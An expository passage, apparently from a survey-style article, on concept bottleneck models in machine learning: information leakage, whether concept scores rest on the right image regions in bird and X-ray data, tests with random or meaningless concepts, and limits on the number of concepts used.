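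How much a model responded to corrected concepts depended on how it was trained. Some leaky models barely responded when they had only 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy was an extra training penalty, calculated by setting every concept to its true value, recomputing the answer and measuring the remaining error. The label predictor then has to use the true concept values and take from the unnamed ones only the information that the true values lack.

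Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation is split into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a remainder Rᵢ, and R is all the remainders together. X is the input, C is the full list of true concept values, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

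The vertical bar means "given that we know". Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain any information in the input about the answer that the named concepts leave out. Localization requires each concept's own contribution to stay in the part that a correction replaces. In the crow and grackle vectors, the first number is the replaceable part and the second is the remainder.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that the penalty leads to sufficiency if corrections are already localized, but does not prove that it leads to localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it does because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a corrected value where it stands is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. One experiment supports this. In an ordinary network trained with the penalty but not trained directly to predict concepts, the values chosen for corrections came to match their concepts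 with an average AUC of 0.81.

Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the leaky model used the named concepts in a normal way, by comparing its five largest weights for each species with those of the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independently trained models (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that the leaky model gives the named concepts sensible weights. But it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the other 500 values, since many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The leaky model's lead of nearly 26 percentage points suggests that these values often decide the answer. A birdwatcher who wants accurate identifications and the ability to correct them may accept that, but an auditor can't if they have to confirm that a decision rests only on approved criteria.

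*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that well-controlled leakage about the answer can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. One reason is that correcting one concept doesn't remove what other scores contain about it. If a birdwatcher corrects the grackle's eye colour, the wing score still contains information about the old eye colour, and the label predictor receives conflicting signals.

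Leakage also raises a safety objection, because the leaked information may include spurious correlations such as the make of a scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this concern legitimate and doesn't try to rebut it, because all neural networks can learn such shortcuts. That is true, but people often choose a concept model so that they can notice shortcuts, and a shortcut in an unnamed value is harder to notice because it has no label.

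### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence that leakage is harmful comes from earlier work by Espinosa Zarlenga's own group. In their 2025 experiments with noisy photographs, leaky models did not fully recover even when every concept was corrected, a failure they call *leakage poisoning*. In a concept embedding model, a correction sets p to 1, but the network has already computed v⁺ from the noisy photograph, so the label predictor still receives numbers unlike those it was trained on.

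A model that relies on extra information from the input is thus more accurate on familiar data and harder to correct on unfamiliar data. The 2025 paper tries to reduce this conflict with a model called MixCEM. It gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent, and adds an input-dependent part to each:

v⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × input-dependent part

H(p) measures how uncertain the concept prediction p is, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.5 the input-dependent part disappears, and at p = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. The researchers chose this design because an earlier concept embedding model's concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy photographs. They report that MixCEM responded much better to corrections than earlier leaky models, on both familiar and altered inputs.

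The safeguard works only if the model is uncertain when it should be. If a new scanner leaves a mark that the model scores as a bone spur with p = 0.99, nearly all of the leaked information will still reach the label predictor. A radiologist can correct the bone spur score but not the leaked information.

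## Where the accuracy of bird classifiers comes from

Many concept models identify more than 70% of the birds in CUB, the photo collection researchers most often use to compare these models. In an October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues investigated how much of this accuracy comes from the named concepts and whether a score such as "red wing" depends on the wing at all.

### Two sets of labels that disagree

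Saralajew and colleagues compared the online workers' marks for individual photographs with the species lists that Koh and colleagues made from them by majority vote. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the marks that workers had said they were sure about left 55% of the pairs and raised the agreement only to 84%, so hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

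In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species list leaves out, for example because only the females have it. In the rest, the list includes an attribute that the worker didn't mark, often because the leg or tail was out of view. Some disagreements are plainly the worker's mistakes. In one photograph of only a bird's head, the worker marked attributes of the body and tail.

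A concept predictor that reproduced every worker's judgement exactly would therefore score 82% against the species lists. The ordinary concept bottleneck model in the audit scored 94.8%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy well above 82% must come from recognising the species. This is slightly too strong, because a model that identified visible features more accurately than the workers did might also agree with the lists more often. It still could not detect features hidden in the photograph, such as the colour of a leg behind a branch.

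In the audit, ordinary models trained on the workers' marks scored about 80% against those marks and 84% against the species lists, which they had never been trained on. Training may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or the models may have partly learned to recognise species.

### Recognising the species first

A network can get every species-level concept right by identifying the species first and then outputting that species' attributes, which is the reverse of what its designers intended. For example, it might recognise a crow from the shape of its head and then output "black legs" even though the photograph doesn't show the legs. Training doesn't discourage this, because every crow photograph is labelled with the same attributes.

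A network can predict concepts accurately without being especially good at recognising species. Suppose it identifies 75% of the birds correctly, and when it is wrong it picks a similar species that shares 90% of the right attributes. Its concept accuracy is then 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 90% = 97.5%. The label predictor turns the predicted attributes back into a species. The network has produced 112 named scores along the way, but they describe the species it picked in general rather than the bird in the photograph.

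Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts could identify a species if they described the individual photograph. To do this, they trained a weighted sum, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the workers' marks, without any images. The best result was 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They couldn't use the species lists because each list identifies its species.

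Accuracy could exceed 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and a yes-or-no mark for "red belly" discards the shade of red, which a score could legitimately express. In the audit, the figure serves as the middle of a rough band. The audit starts from Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete concept list may need extra information, and is meant to find where that information enters.

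### Answers that bypass the concept scores

The model may predict the species without relying on its concept scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model, recorded its scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from them. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, the model is probably using something besides the scores.

| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap (points) | Probe on rounded scores |
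|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |
| Ordinary | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| Ordinary | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |

A gap is unsurprising for concept embedding models, which give the label predictor a whole vector for each concept. A linear probe on those vectors reached 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with per-photograph labels, close to the models' own accuracy, so it can recover the missing information from the vectors. The label predictor of an ordinary model receives only the scores, so its smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The audit suggests they arise partly because the probe and the label predictor were trained differently.

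A small gap doesn't rule out leakage through the scores themselves. With species labels, even the rounded scores were enough to identify nearly 70% of the birds, almost twice the 37.5% possible with the workers' marks.

### Smaller patches and less species information

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of this information by training variants of one network design. The network computes features at many locations in the photograph and compares them with a learned vector for each concept. Each concept's score is its best match across all locations. A linear probe then predicts the species from these scores alone, so its accuracy measures how much species information they contain.

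The main comparison restricted the area that each feature can depend on. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a feature can depend on most or all of the photograph, so a bird's head can raise the score for "brown tail". In a BagNet, each feature depends on one small square patch. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of the 224 by 224 pixel photographs. All the models in the table learned from species labels.

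| Area behind each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet scores seems to come from outside any one small patch. However, a 9-pixel patch also excludes legitimate evidence, such as the pattern of a whole wing, and concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy. Replacing ResNet with BagNet also changes more than the patch size, and the audit didn't test every combination of settings. The drop from 72% to 43% therefore doesn't measure exactly how much information was illegitimate.

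The joint training result is easier to interpret because the network and patch size stayed the same. Adding the species task raised the scores' accuracy in predicting species from 43% to 55%, but lowered their accuracy on the concepts they are supposed to measure from 90% to 71%.

The audit also examined two other possible sources. One was that the concepts usually share a single set of features. In this design, sharing lowered every score. With 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy fell to 77% and species accuracy to 21%, probably because the colour and pattern of the same wing had to fit into one feature vector.

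The other was the way ordinary models calculate a score:

score = length of w × length of g × cos θ

Here g is the feature vector for the photograph, w is the concept's weight vector, and θ is the angle between them. A longer g raises every positive score, even if the photograph doesn't match any of the concepts better. In a separate experiment on an ordinary model, the lengths of g and w accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carry species information. Fixing the lengths also limited every score to the range from −1 to 1, which can make training harder and may explain some of the drop.

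### Heads that stand in for wings and tails

With 33-pixel patches, researchers can trace each score to the patch that produced it. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and whose body part was visible.

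| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained with species labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label, so a patch showing the head predicts "white tail" about as well as it predicts "white crown". This model's scores identified 43% of the species, close to the 37.5% from the workers' marks, so it had roughly the right amount of species information, but much of it came from the wrong part of the bird.

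Per-photograph labels reduced the bias towards the head but did not solve the problem. In a stricter test, the researchers took concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether each concept's score came from a place closer to its own part than to the other. It did 56.9% of the time with per-photograph labels and 51.9% with species labels, where chance is 50%. Tails and legs are also hard to locate on a coarse grid of patches because they are small and near the edge of the bird.

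### Blurring the evidence

Blurring a body part and measuring the change in its concept score works on any model, including those whose features combine information from the whole photograph. If the score for "white tail" depends on the tail, blurring the tail should lower the score more than blurring somewhere else.

In the 33-pixel model, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random place. In a concept embedding model, the drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random blur. The two drops aren't directly comparable because the first model's scores run from −1 to 1, while the second model's are probabilities from 0 to 1, and a probability near 1 may barely change even when the evidence for it weakens considerably. The models also used different networks and different crops of the photographs. Comparisons within each model are safer,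 and in the concept embedding model, a random blur produced about half the drop that blurring the correct part did.

The same blurs changed the concept embedding model's species prediction 19.4% of the time, but comparing the concept scores before and after blurring would reveal almost nothing to explain the change.

The 33-pixel model's larger drop came mostly from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by 0.135.

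Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, but their results cast doubt on them. If the "curved beak" score mainly reflects the species, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence of species. It will then treat a birdwatcher's correction the same way, even though the birdwatcher based it only on the beak's shape. Earlier bird experiments found large gains from corrections, but those corrections came from the species lists, so the gains don't show whether a birdwatcher's corrections would help.

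### Earlier signs of the problem

Researchers had suspected for years that models' scores for bird concepts were not based on the body parts the concepts name. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most affected each concept's score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers warned that existing heat-map methods might not suit concept models, so a misplaced map could result from the method rather than the model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also concluded from heat maps that a model can predict a concept such as bill length without detecting the bill.

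*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned these observations into a benchmark. The researchers drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the hottest point of each heat map and counted how often the box contained the right body part. Across eight image networks, ordinary concept models scored between 11.7% and 26.2%. In one example, a model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, although the heat map was centred on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

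Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided relying on heat maps by blacking out either the part of the picture that a concept describes or an unrelated part. The concept scores changed by 0.113 on average when the described part was hidden and by 0.107 when the unrelated part was hidden. A model could still predict the colour of a tail when the tail was blacked out.

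They also proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose a model already knows s other attributes of the bird. Each is present in at least a share β of photographs and, when present, indicates the tail colour correctly with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor can get the tail colour wrong at most this often without using the tail:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The last term is the probability that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of photographs and 95% reliable, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. When many attributes on a concept list are correlated, a model can easily be accurate without using the right part of the photograph.

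### Playing cards, knees and everyday photographs

The audit covers only CUB, which is an extreme case because all images of a species share the same concept labels. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether such labels are the cause by generating pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards and the class to predict was the poker hand, so every label was correct and every concept was visible.

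When the program dealt the cards at random, typically 70% to 80% of the positive influence on a card's score came from that card. The researchers then allowed only one fixed set of three cards for each type of hand, which imitates the species lists. Concept accuracy rose slightly, from 99.93% to 99.99%, but most scores now depended on the wrong cards. For example, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn from training which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands with different neighbours, and the model did learn to use the right card for it.

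This is strong evidence that labels that always occur together can prevent grounding even when every label is correct. Labelling each image separately helps, but real images are messier than cards. On chest X-rays, Furby and colleagues found that models trained on fixed sets of findings used nearly the same area of the image for every finding. Models trained on each X-ray's own findings used different areas, but even for the best-located finding, less than 40% of the influence came from the region radiologists had outlined.

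Knee X-rays also have their own labels, but joint training can still add information to the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with one concept each and compared each model with a predictor that received that concept's recorded value. If the score expressed only its concept, the model could hardly do better than the recorded value. The jointly trained models had grade errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors using recorded values. A model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single score contained nearly as much information about the grade as the full set.

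The problem seems milder when concepts are separate objects. In everyday photographs, Raman and colleagues found that blacking out an object changed its score by 0.144, while blacking out an unrelated object changed it by 0.095. In simple pictures of triangles and squares placed independently, the figures for one of their models were 0.500 and 0.052. The researchers could still push a shape's score in that model from one extreme to the other by carefully altering pixels elsewhere. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such alterations, so this result is more relevant to security than to everyday grounding.

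In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that when models learn concepts without human labels, their concept scores depend only weakly on the relevant image region. After they blacked out that region, the scores kept 87% to 90% of their value on birds, 94% to 99% on other animals and 81% to 89% on photographs of skin disease. Their own model, which learns a typical image feature for each concept, did better, but its scores still kept 66% to 88% of their value.

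### Tying concepts to parts of the picture

Huang and colleagues blamed the usual averaging of features over the whole picture before predicting the concepts. They replaced the average with 2,000 *prototypes*, learned patterns that the model compares with each location separately, and added training terms to keep features aligned with their positions. Their benchmark score rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, without reducing species accuracy or using labels for the positions of parts.

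The improvement may not carry over to other networks. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve earlier concept models on a newer image network and tested them with a similar measure. The prototype model scored 27.6% on birds, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary sequentially trained model.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, use prototypes that people can look at. Their model works in four steps:

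1. A separate program cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
2. The model matches each part to the most similar prototype, which is an actual piece of a training picture.
3. The part takes on the concepts listed for that prototype in a table.
4. The label predictor uses those concepts to produce the answer.

A person can read the table, notice a prototype that shows a 1 but has the concept "digit 5", and correct or delete it. In a test on handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels, correcting such entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. Unlike correcting a single score, correcting the table also repairs the model for future pictures.

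On birds, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary one, at 63.4% against 63.6%. But for this test Colamonaco and colleagues skipped the first step and treated the whole photograph as one part. The model therefore finds the most similar whole photograph and copies its concepts, which is close to recognising the species first. A reader of the table can confirm that a prototype shows a bird with black wings, but can't tell whether the wings affected the match.

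A more direct remedy is to show the model where each concept is. Yan and colleagues map the evidence for each concept across the picture and use the map's average as the concept's score. On training images where people have marked the relevant region, extra training terms favour evidence inside the region and penalise evidence outside it. Another term trains the score to fall further when that region is blurred than when a different part is.

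They tested this on six collections of images, including household objects, monuments, faces and birds. The heat maps touched the right region 83% to 99.9% of the time, and the model beat all twelve earlier models on every collection. Marking regions and concepts on 5% of the training images was enough for the model to beat them.

Without the extra terms, the same model's localisation score on birds fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, while its species accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.2% and its concept predictions were about as good. A developer who looked only at task accuracy and concept accuracy would have no reason to prefer the grounded version.

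The high localisation scores partly reflect training on the same kind of region marks that the test uses, and the test also counts near misses as correct. A well-placed map doesn't prove that the score depends on that place, because features at one location can contain information from elsewhere in the picture. Yan and colleagues therefore removed the regions from test images as well, using a different method from the one in training. The average drop in a concept's score ranged from 3.26 standard deviations on one collection to 0.20 on another. On some collections, removing an unrelated region lowered the score by at least 0.20 standard deviations.

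## Concept lists written by machines, and tests with meaningless concepts

Marking concepts by hand takes time and expertise, even for 5% of the training images. Many recent concept models use no hand-made concept labels, because a language model writes the list of concepts and another model scores them. A simple test of these models is to replace the list with nonsense, rebuild the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Several well-known designs lose almost no accuracy in this test.

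### A direction for each concept

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted networks that somebody had already trained. An image network turns each picture into a list of internal values, called its embedding, which works like the coordinates of a point in space. The conversion has three steps:

1. For each concept, collect 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, and find the flat boundary that best separates their embeddings. The direction at right angles to this boundary represents the concept.
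2. Project the embedding of each new picture onto every concept direction. To do this, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the squared length of the direction.
3. Train a weighted sum that predicts the category from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

For example, suppose a picture's embedding is (3, 1) and the direction for "stripes" is (1, 1). The stripes score is (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.

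The original network doesn't change, and the concept pictures can come from a different collection. With only eight dermatological concepts, a converted skin-lesion model reached an AUC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original. On a second collection of lesions, the converted model scored 0.736 and the original 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original, which is hard to accept for the second.

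The gap was larger for CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 100 categories. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding a second predictor, which uses the whole embedding to correct the concept-based answer, raised accuracy to 68.0%. The researchers report that this predictor mostly changes the concept-based answer when that answer is wrong, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. A developer can remove a fault by editing the concept weights, but can't fix the second predictor this way because it has no named concepts.

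The researchers could also skip the example pictures by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP gives pictures and phrases embeddings in the same space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept's direction. For CIFAR-100, the researchers took 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Accuracy without the second predictor rose to 60.0%. CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

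### Lists written by GPT-3

The next step was to have a language model write the phrases. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses GPT-3 to list visual features for each category. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches each image, and a new layer learns to produce concept scores from the internal values of an existing network. A sparse weighted sum of these concept scores determines the category. LaBo, another 2023 method, uses CLIP's scores directly, with 50 phrases per category by default. For the 200 bird species in CUB, that makes 10,000 phrases, far more than anyone would check.

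The label-free paper acknowledges that GPT-3's lists vary from run to run and can miss things an expert would include. It suggests involving an expert, and recommends methods that use hand-made labels where these exist, as in some medical datasets. Some of the phrases in the lists also describe nothing visible. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, point to "loud music" in one of the label-free lists. An image-and-text model will still score every photograph for it, and the score may help the label predictor.

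### Random words work almost as well

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced each of GPT-3's bird attributes with one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, predictions from the random words were as accurate as those from the real attributes. The random words' accuracy changed little at 256 concepts but dropped sharply at 64.

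Their explanation is that the embeddings of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, and scores along enough unrelated directions preserve the whole embedding. For example, the embedding (3, 1) scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on the direction (1, 1) and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on the direction (1, −1). Adding the two scores gives 3 and subtracting the second from the first gives 1, which are the original values. A label predictor can do this arithmetic whether the directions are named "stripes" and "fur" or "pizza" and "Tuesday".

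The researchers also tested phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These phrases point in similar directions, so a long list of them preserves less of the embedding. They did worse than random words when the list was long, but better when it was short.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the problem is built into designs with two linear layers. If the concept layer multiplies the embedding z by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the scores by W_F, then

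answer = W_F (W_c z) = (W_F W_c) z

The two matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the model has the same form as a linear classifier applied directly to the embedding. On 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, such models exceeded 85% accuracy when the concepts were strings of random letters, and also when they were words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

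Tapli and colleagues split the concept layer in two and set negative values to zero in between, so that the matrices no longer merge. Using meaningless concepts instead of relevant ones then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. This is an improvement, but the models scored above 80% with relevant concepts, so with meaningless ones they still scored far above the 1% expected from guessing.

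They also propose a way to check a list before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches ln 100, about 4.61, when all 100 are equal. On the ImageNet categories, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random letters. On birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The image-and-text model was barely more selective with bird attributes than with legal terms, which is a reason to distrust its bird scores.

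### Limiting each category to five concepts

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of the random-word result. They consider a concept layer with random weights and no training at all. Let d be the number of values in the embedding, k the number of concepts, and w the weights of any linear classifier that uses the embedding directly. A weighted sum of the k random scores can imitate that classifier with an average squared error of at most

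λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. With 512 internal values, 256 random concepts halve the limit on the error, and 512 reduce it to zero. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that the concepts in a long list are meaningful.

Their remedy is to limit how many concepts each category can use. The *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, is the average number of non-zero weights per category. With an NEC of 5, a bird species depends on about five concepts, few enough for a person to read. Five concept scores are usually too few to reconstruct the direct classifier.

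Training a model with a limit of five weights per species differs from displaying only the five largest weights of an ordinary model. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed. In their own model, which they trained with the limit, 0.12% of predictions changed.

That model, VLG-CBM, also gets its concept labels differently. A language model lists features for each category, and an object detector then tries to draw a box around each feature in the training photographs. The method drops any feature the detector never finds, which should remove phrases like "loud music". The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5.

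| Concept layer | Birds, CLIP network | Birds, bird-trained network | ImageNet, ImageNet-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4% | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free | 31.4% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC controls leakage. The results with the CLIP network support this, but the bird-trained network is an exception. With five random directions per species, it identified 68.9% of the birds, compared with 53.5% for the label-free model. The bird-trained network's embeddings presumably separate the species so well that a few arbitrary directions are enough to identify them. A low NEC makes a model easier to read, but developers still need to compare the model with a random layer on the same network.

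### Naming what a network has already learned

A language model that writes a concept list from category names doesn't know what a particular image network can detect. Researchers can instead start from the network's internal values, but a single value often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have values, by giving each feature its own direction. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these features. It is a small network with two layers:

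features = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + b_E)

reconstruction = W_D × features + b

Here a is the list of internal values, W_E and W_D are learned matrices, b and b_E are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between a and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so the autoencoder learns to represent each picture with only a few features.

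De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, built concept models this way at the Politecnico di Milano and MIT. On average, fewer than eight of the 512 features in their bird autoencoder were active for a photograph. Their method continues as follows:

1. Discard features that are almost never active.
2. Show the language model GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant area highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, which must not be the name of a category. Merge names that mean nearly the same thing.
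3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures.
4. Train a new concept layer on those marks, and then a sparse weighted sum that predicts the category.

This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or a little over $420 for ImageNet.

The researchers train the new layer to match GPT-4.1's marks rather than using the autoencoder's features directly as concept scores, because a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what it responds to. If GPT-4.1 names a feature "black mask across eyes" when it really responds to the whole head, the new layer may still learn the mask. But the finished model explains only its own predictions, not those of the original network, which may still use the whole head.

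De Santis and colleagues also count concepts differently. For each category and picture, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs of the results, and count how many concepts account for 95% of the total. The average of these counts is the *number of contributing concepts*, or NCC. A category can then have many concepts for its different appearances, as long as few of them matter for any one picture. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5.

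| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

De Santis and colleagues had to modify VLG-CBM because its concept labels revealed the category. The original method looks for a feature only in photographs of the categories it was listed for, so a feature listed for one species can only be marked present in photographs of that species. Learning to detect the feature is then nearly the same as learning to detect the species. To demonstrate this, they replaced the bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza". With these phrases, the original VLG-CBM nearly matched the unrestricted network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, so one or two meaningless concepts were enough to identify a bird. When the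 detector looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped for both real and random phrases, and the real ones did slightly better when few concepts contributed.

Their own model passed this test only partly. It was more accurate with its real concepts than with random phrases when the NCC was between 3 and 5, but the difference disappeared with 10 or more contributing concepts. They say that limiting the NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, and that there is still no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

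The quality of the labels is also uncertain. The bird concept scores matched GPT-4.1's marks with an average AUC of 0.90, but that shows only that the new layer can learn those marks. In a separate test on CUB's human-labelled attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with the online workers 69.5% of the time when it judged 25 photographs at once and 74.0% when it judged them one by one. The workers also made mistakes, so neither figure measures accuracy exactly. Judging every picture separately would have raised the cost of marking ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 72.2% to 56.8%, partly because the open model gave many features similar, generic names.

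*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model also scores the candidate concepts and gives low scores to shortcuts such as backgrounds. This can remove a concept named "forest background", but not a feature that responds to forests and is named "brown wing".

### Ravens that are musical instruments

Researchers also use named features to study the knowledge in language models. A language model represents each word by an embedding, and in several studies researchers have used probes to predict human-listed properties from these embeddings. If a probe can predict "is a bird" from the embedding of "raven", they conclude that the embedding contains that knowledge. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning by making the properties false.

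They used embeddings from BERT, an early language model, and a collection of 2,526 properties that people had listed for 541 nouns, with an average of 13.4 per noun. For nouns left out of training, they compared the model's ten highest-scoring properties with the human list. Their measure, F1, combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of listed properties that the model found.

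| What the model had to predict | F1 |
|---|---|
| The real properties | 0.25 |
| The real properties, with random categories | 0.23 |
| Random properties, as many per noun as in the real list | 0.10 |
| Random numbers for every property | 0.01 |

For the second row, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each noun's categories with wrong ones and left its other properties unchanged. A raven, for example, might be listed as a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score barely fell.

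The highest F1 the method could reasonably reach, measured by predicting the properties from the property list itself, was only 0.27. Two-thirds of the properties each belong to only one noun, so a model that hasn't seen that noun can't learn them. BERT's F1 of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum, and a low score on another list might reflect a lower maximum rather than missing knowledge.

The category test is not decisive. F1 averages over all properties, and a raven lost only three, so the score could stay high even if the model could no longer predict any categories. A separate score for the category properties would show whether this happened. The test does establish that a good overall score is no evidence that the model can predict any particular property, such as "is a bird".

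Another experiment used ratings of 534 words on 62 scales, such as how strongly people associate a word with brightness. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.74. The researchers then replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, so "sun" got a 3 on the "bright" scale. The correlation was still 0.71, probably because so many of the new values were tied.

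A different measure did separate real properties from meaningless ones. For each word, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared its ten nearest neighbours in the predicted properties with those in the target list. On the 62 scales, 56% of the neighbours matched for the real ratings, compared with 30% for the word lengths and 19% for random values. BERT's embeddings therefore reflect which things people consider similar. The matches don't show which properties make them similar, since ravens and crows would be neighbours whether the embedding represented "is a bird", "is black" or only that the two words appear in similar sentences.

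Anyone who claims that an embedding contains a feature should also try to predict a scrambled version of that feature, using the same method and the same number of positive examples. The method should predict the real feature clearly better. Even then, the model may not use the information, as with any probe.

### Copying another model's shortcuts

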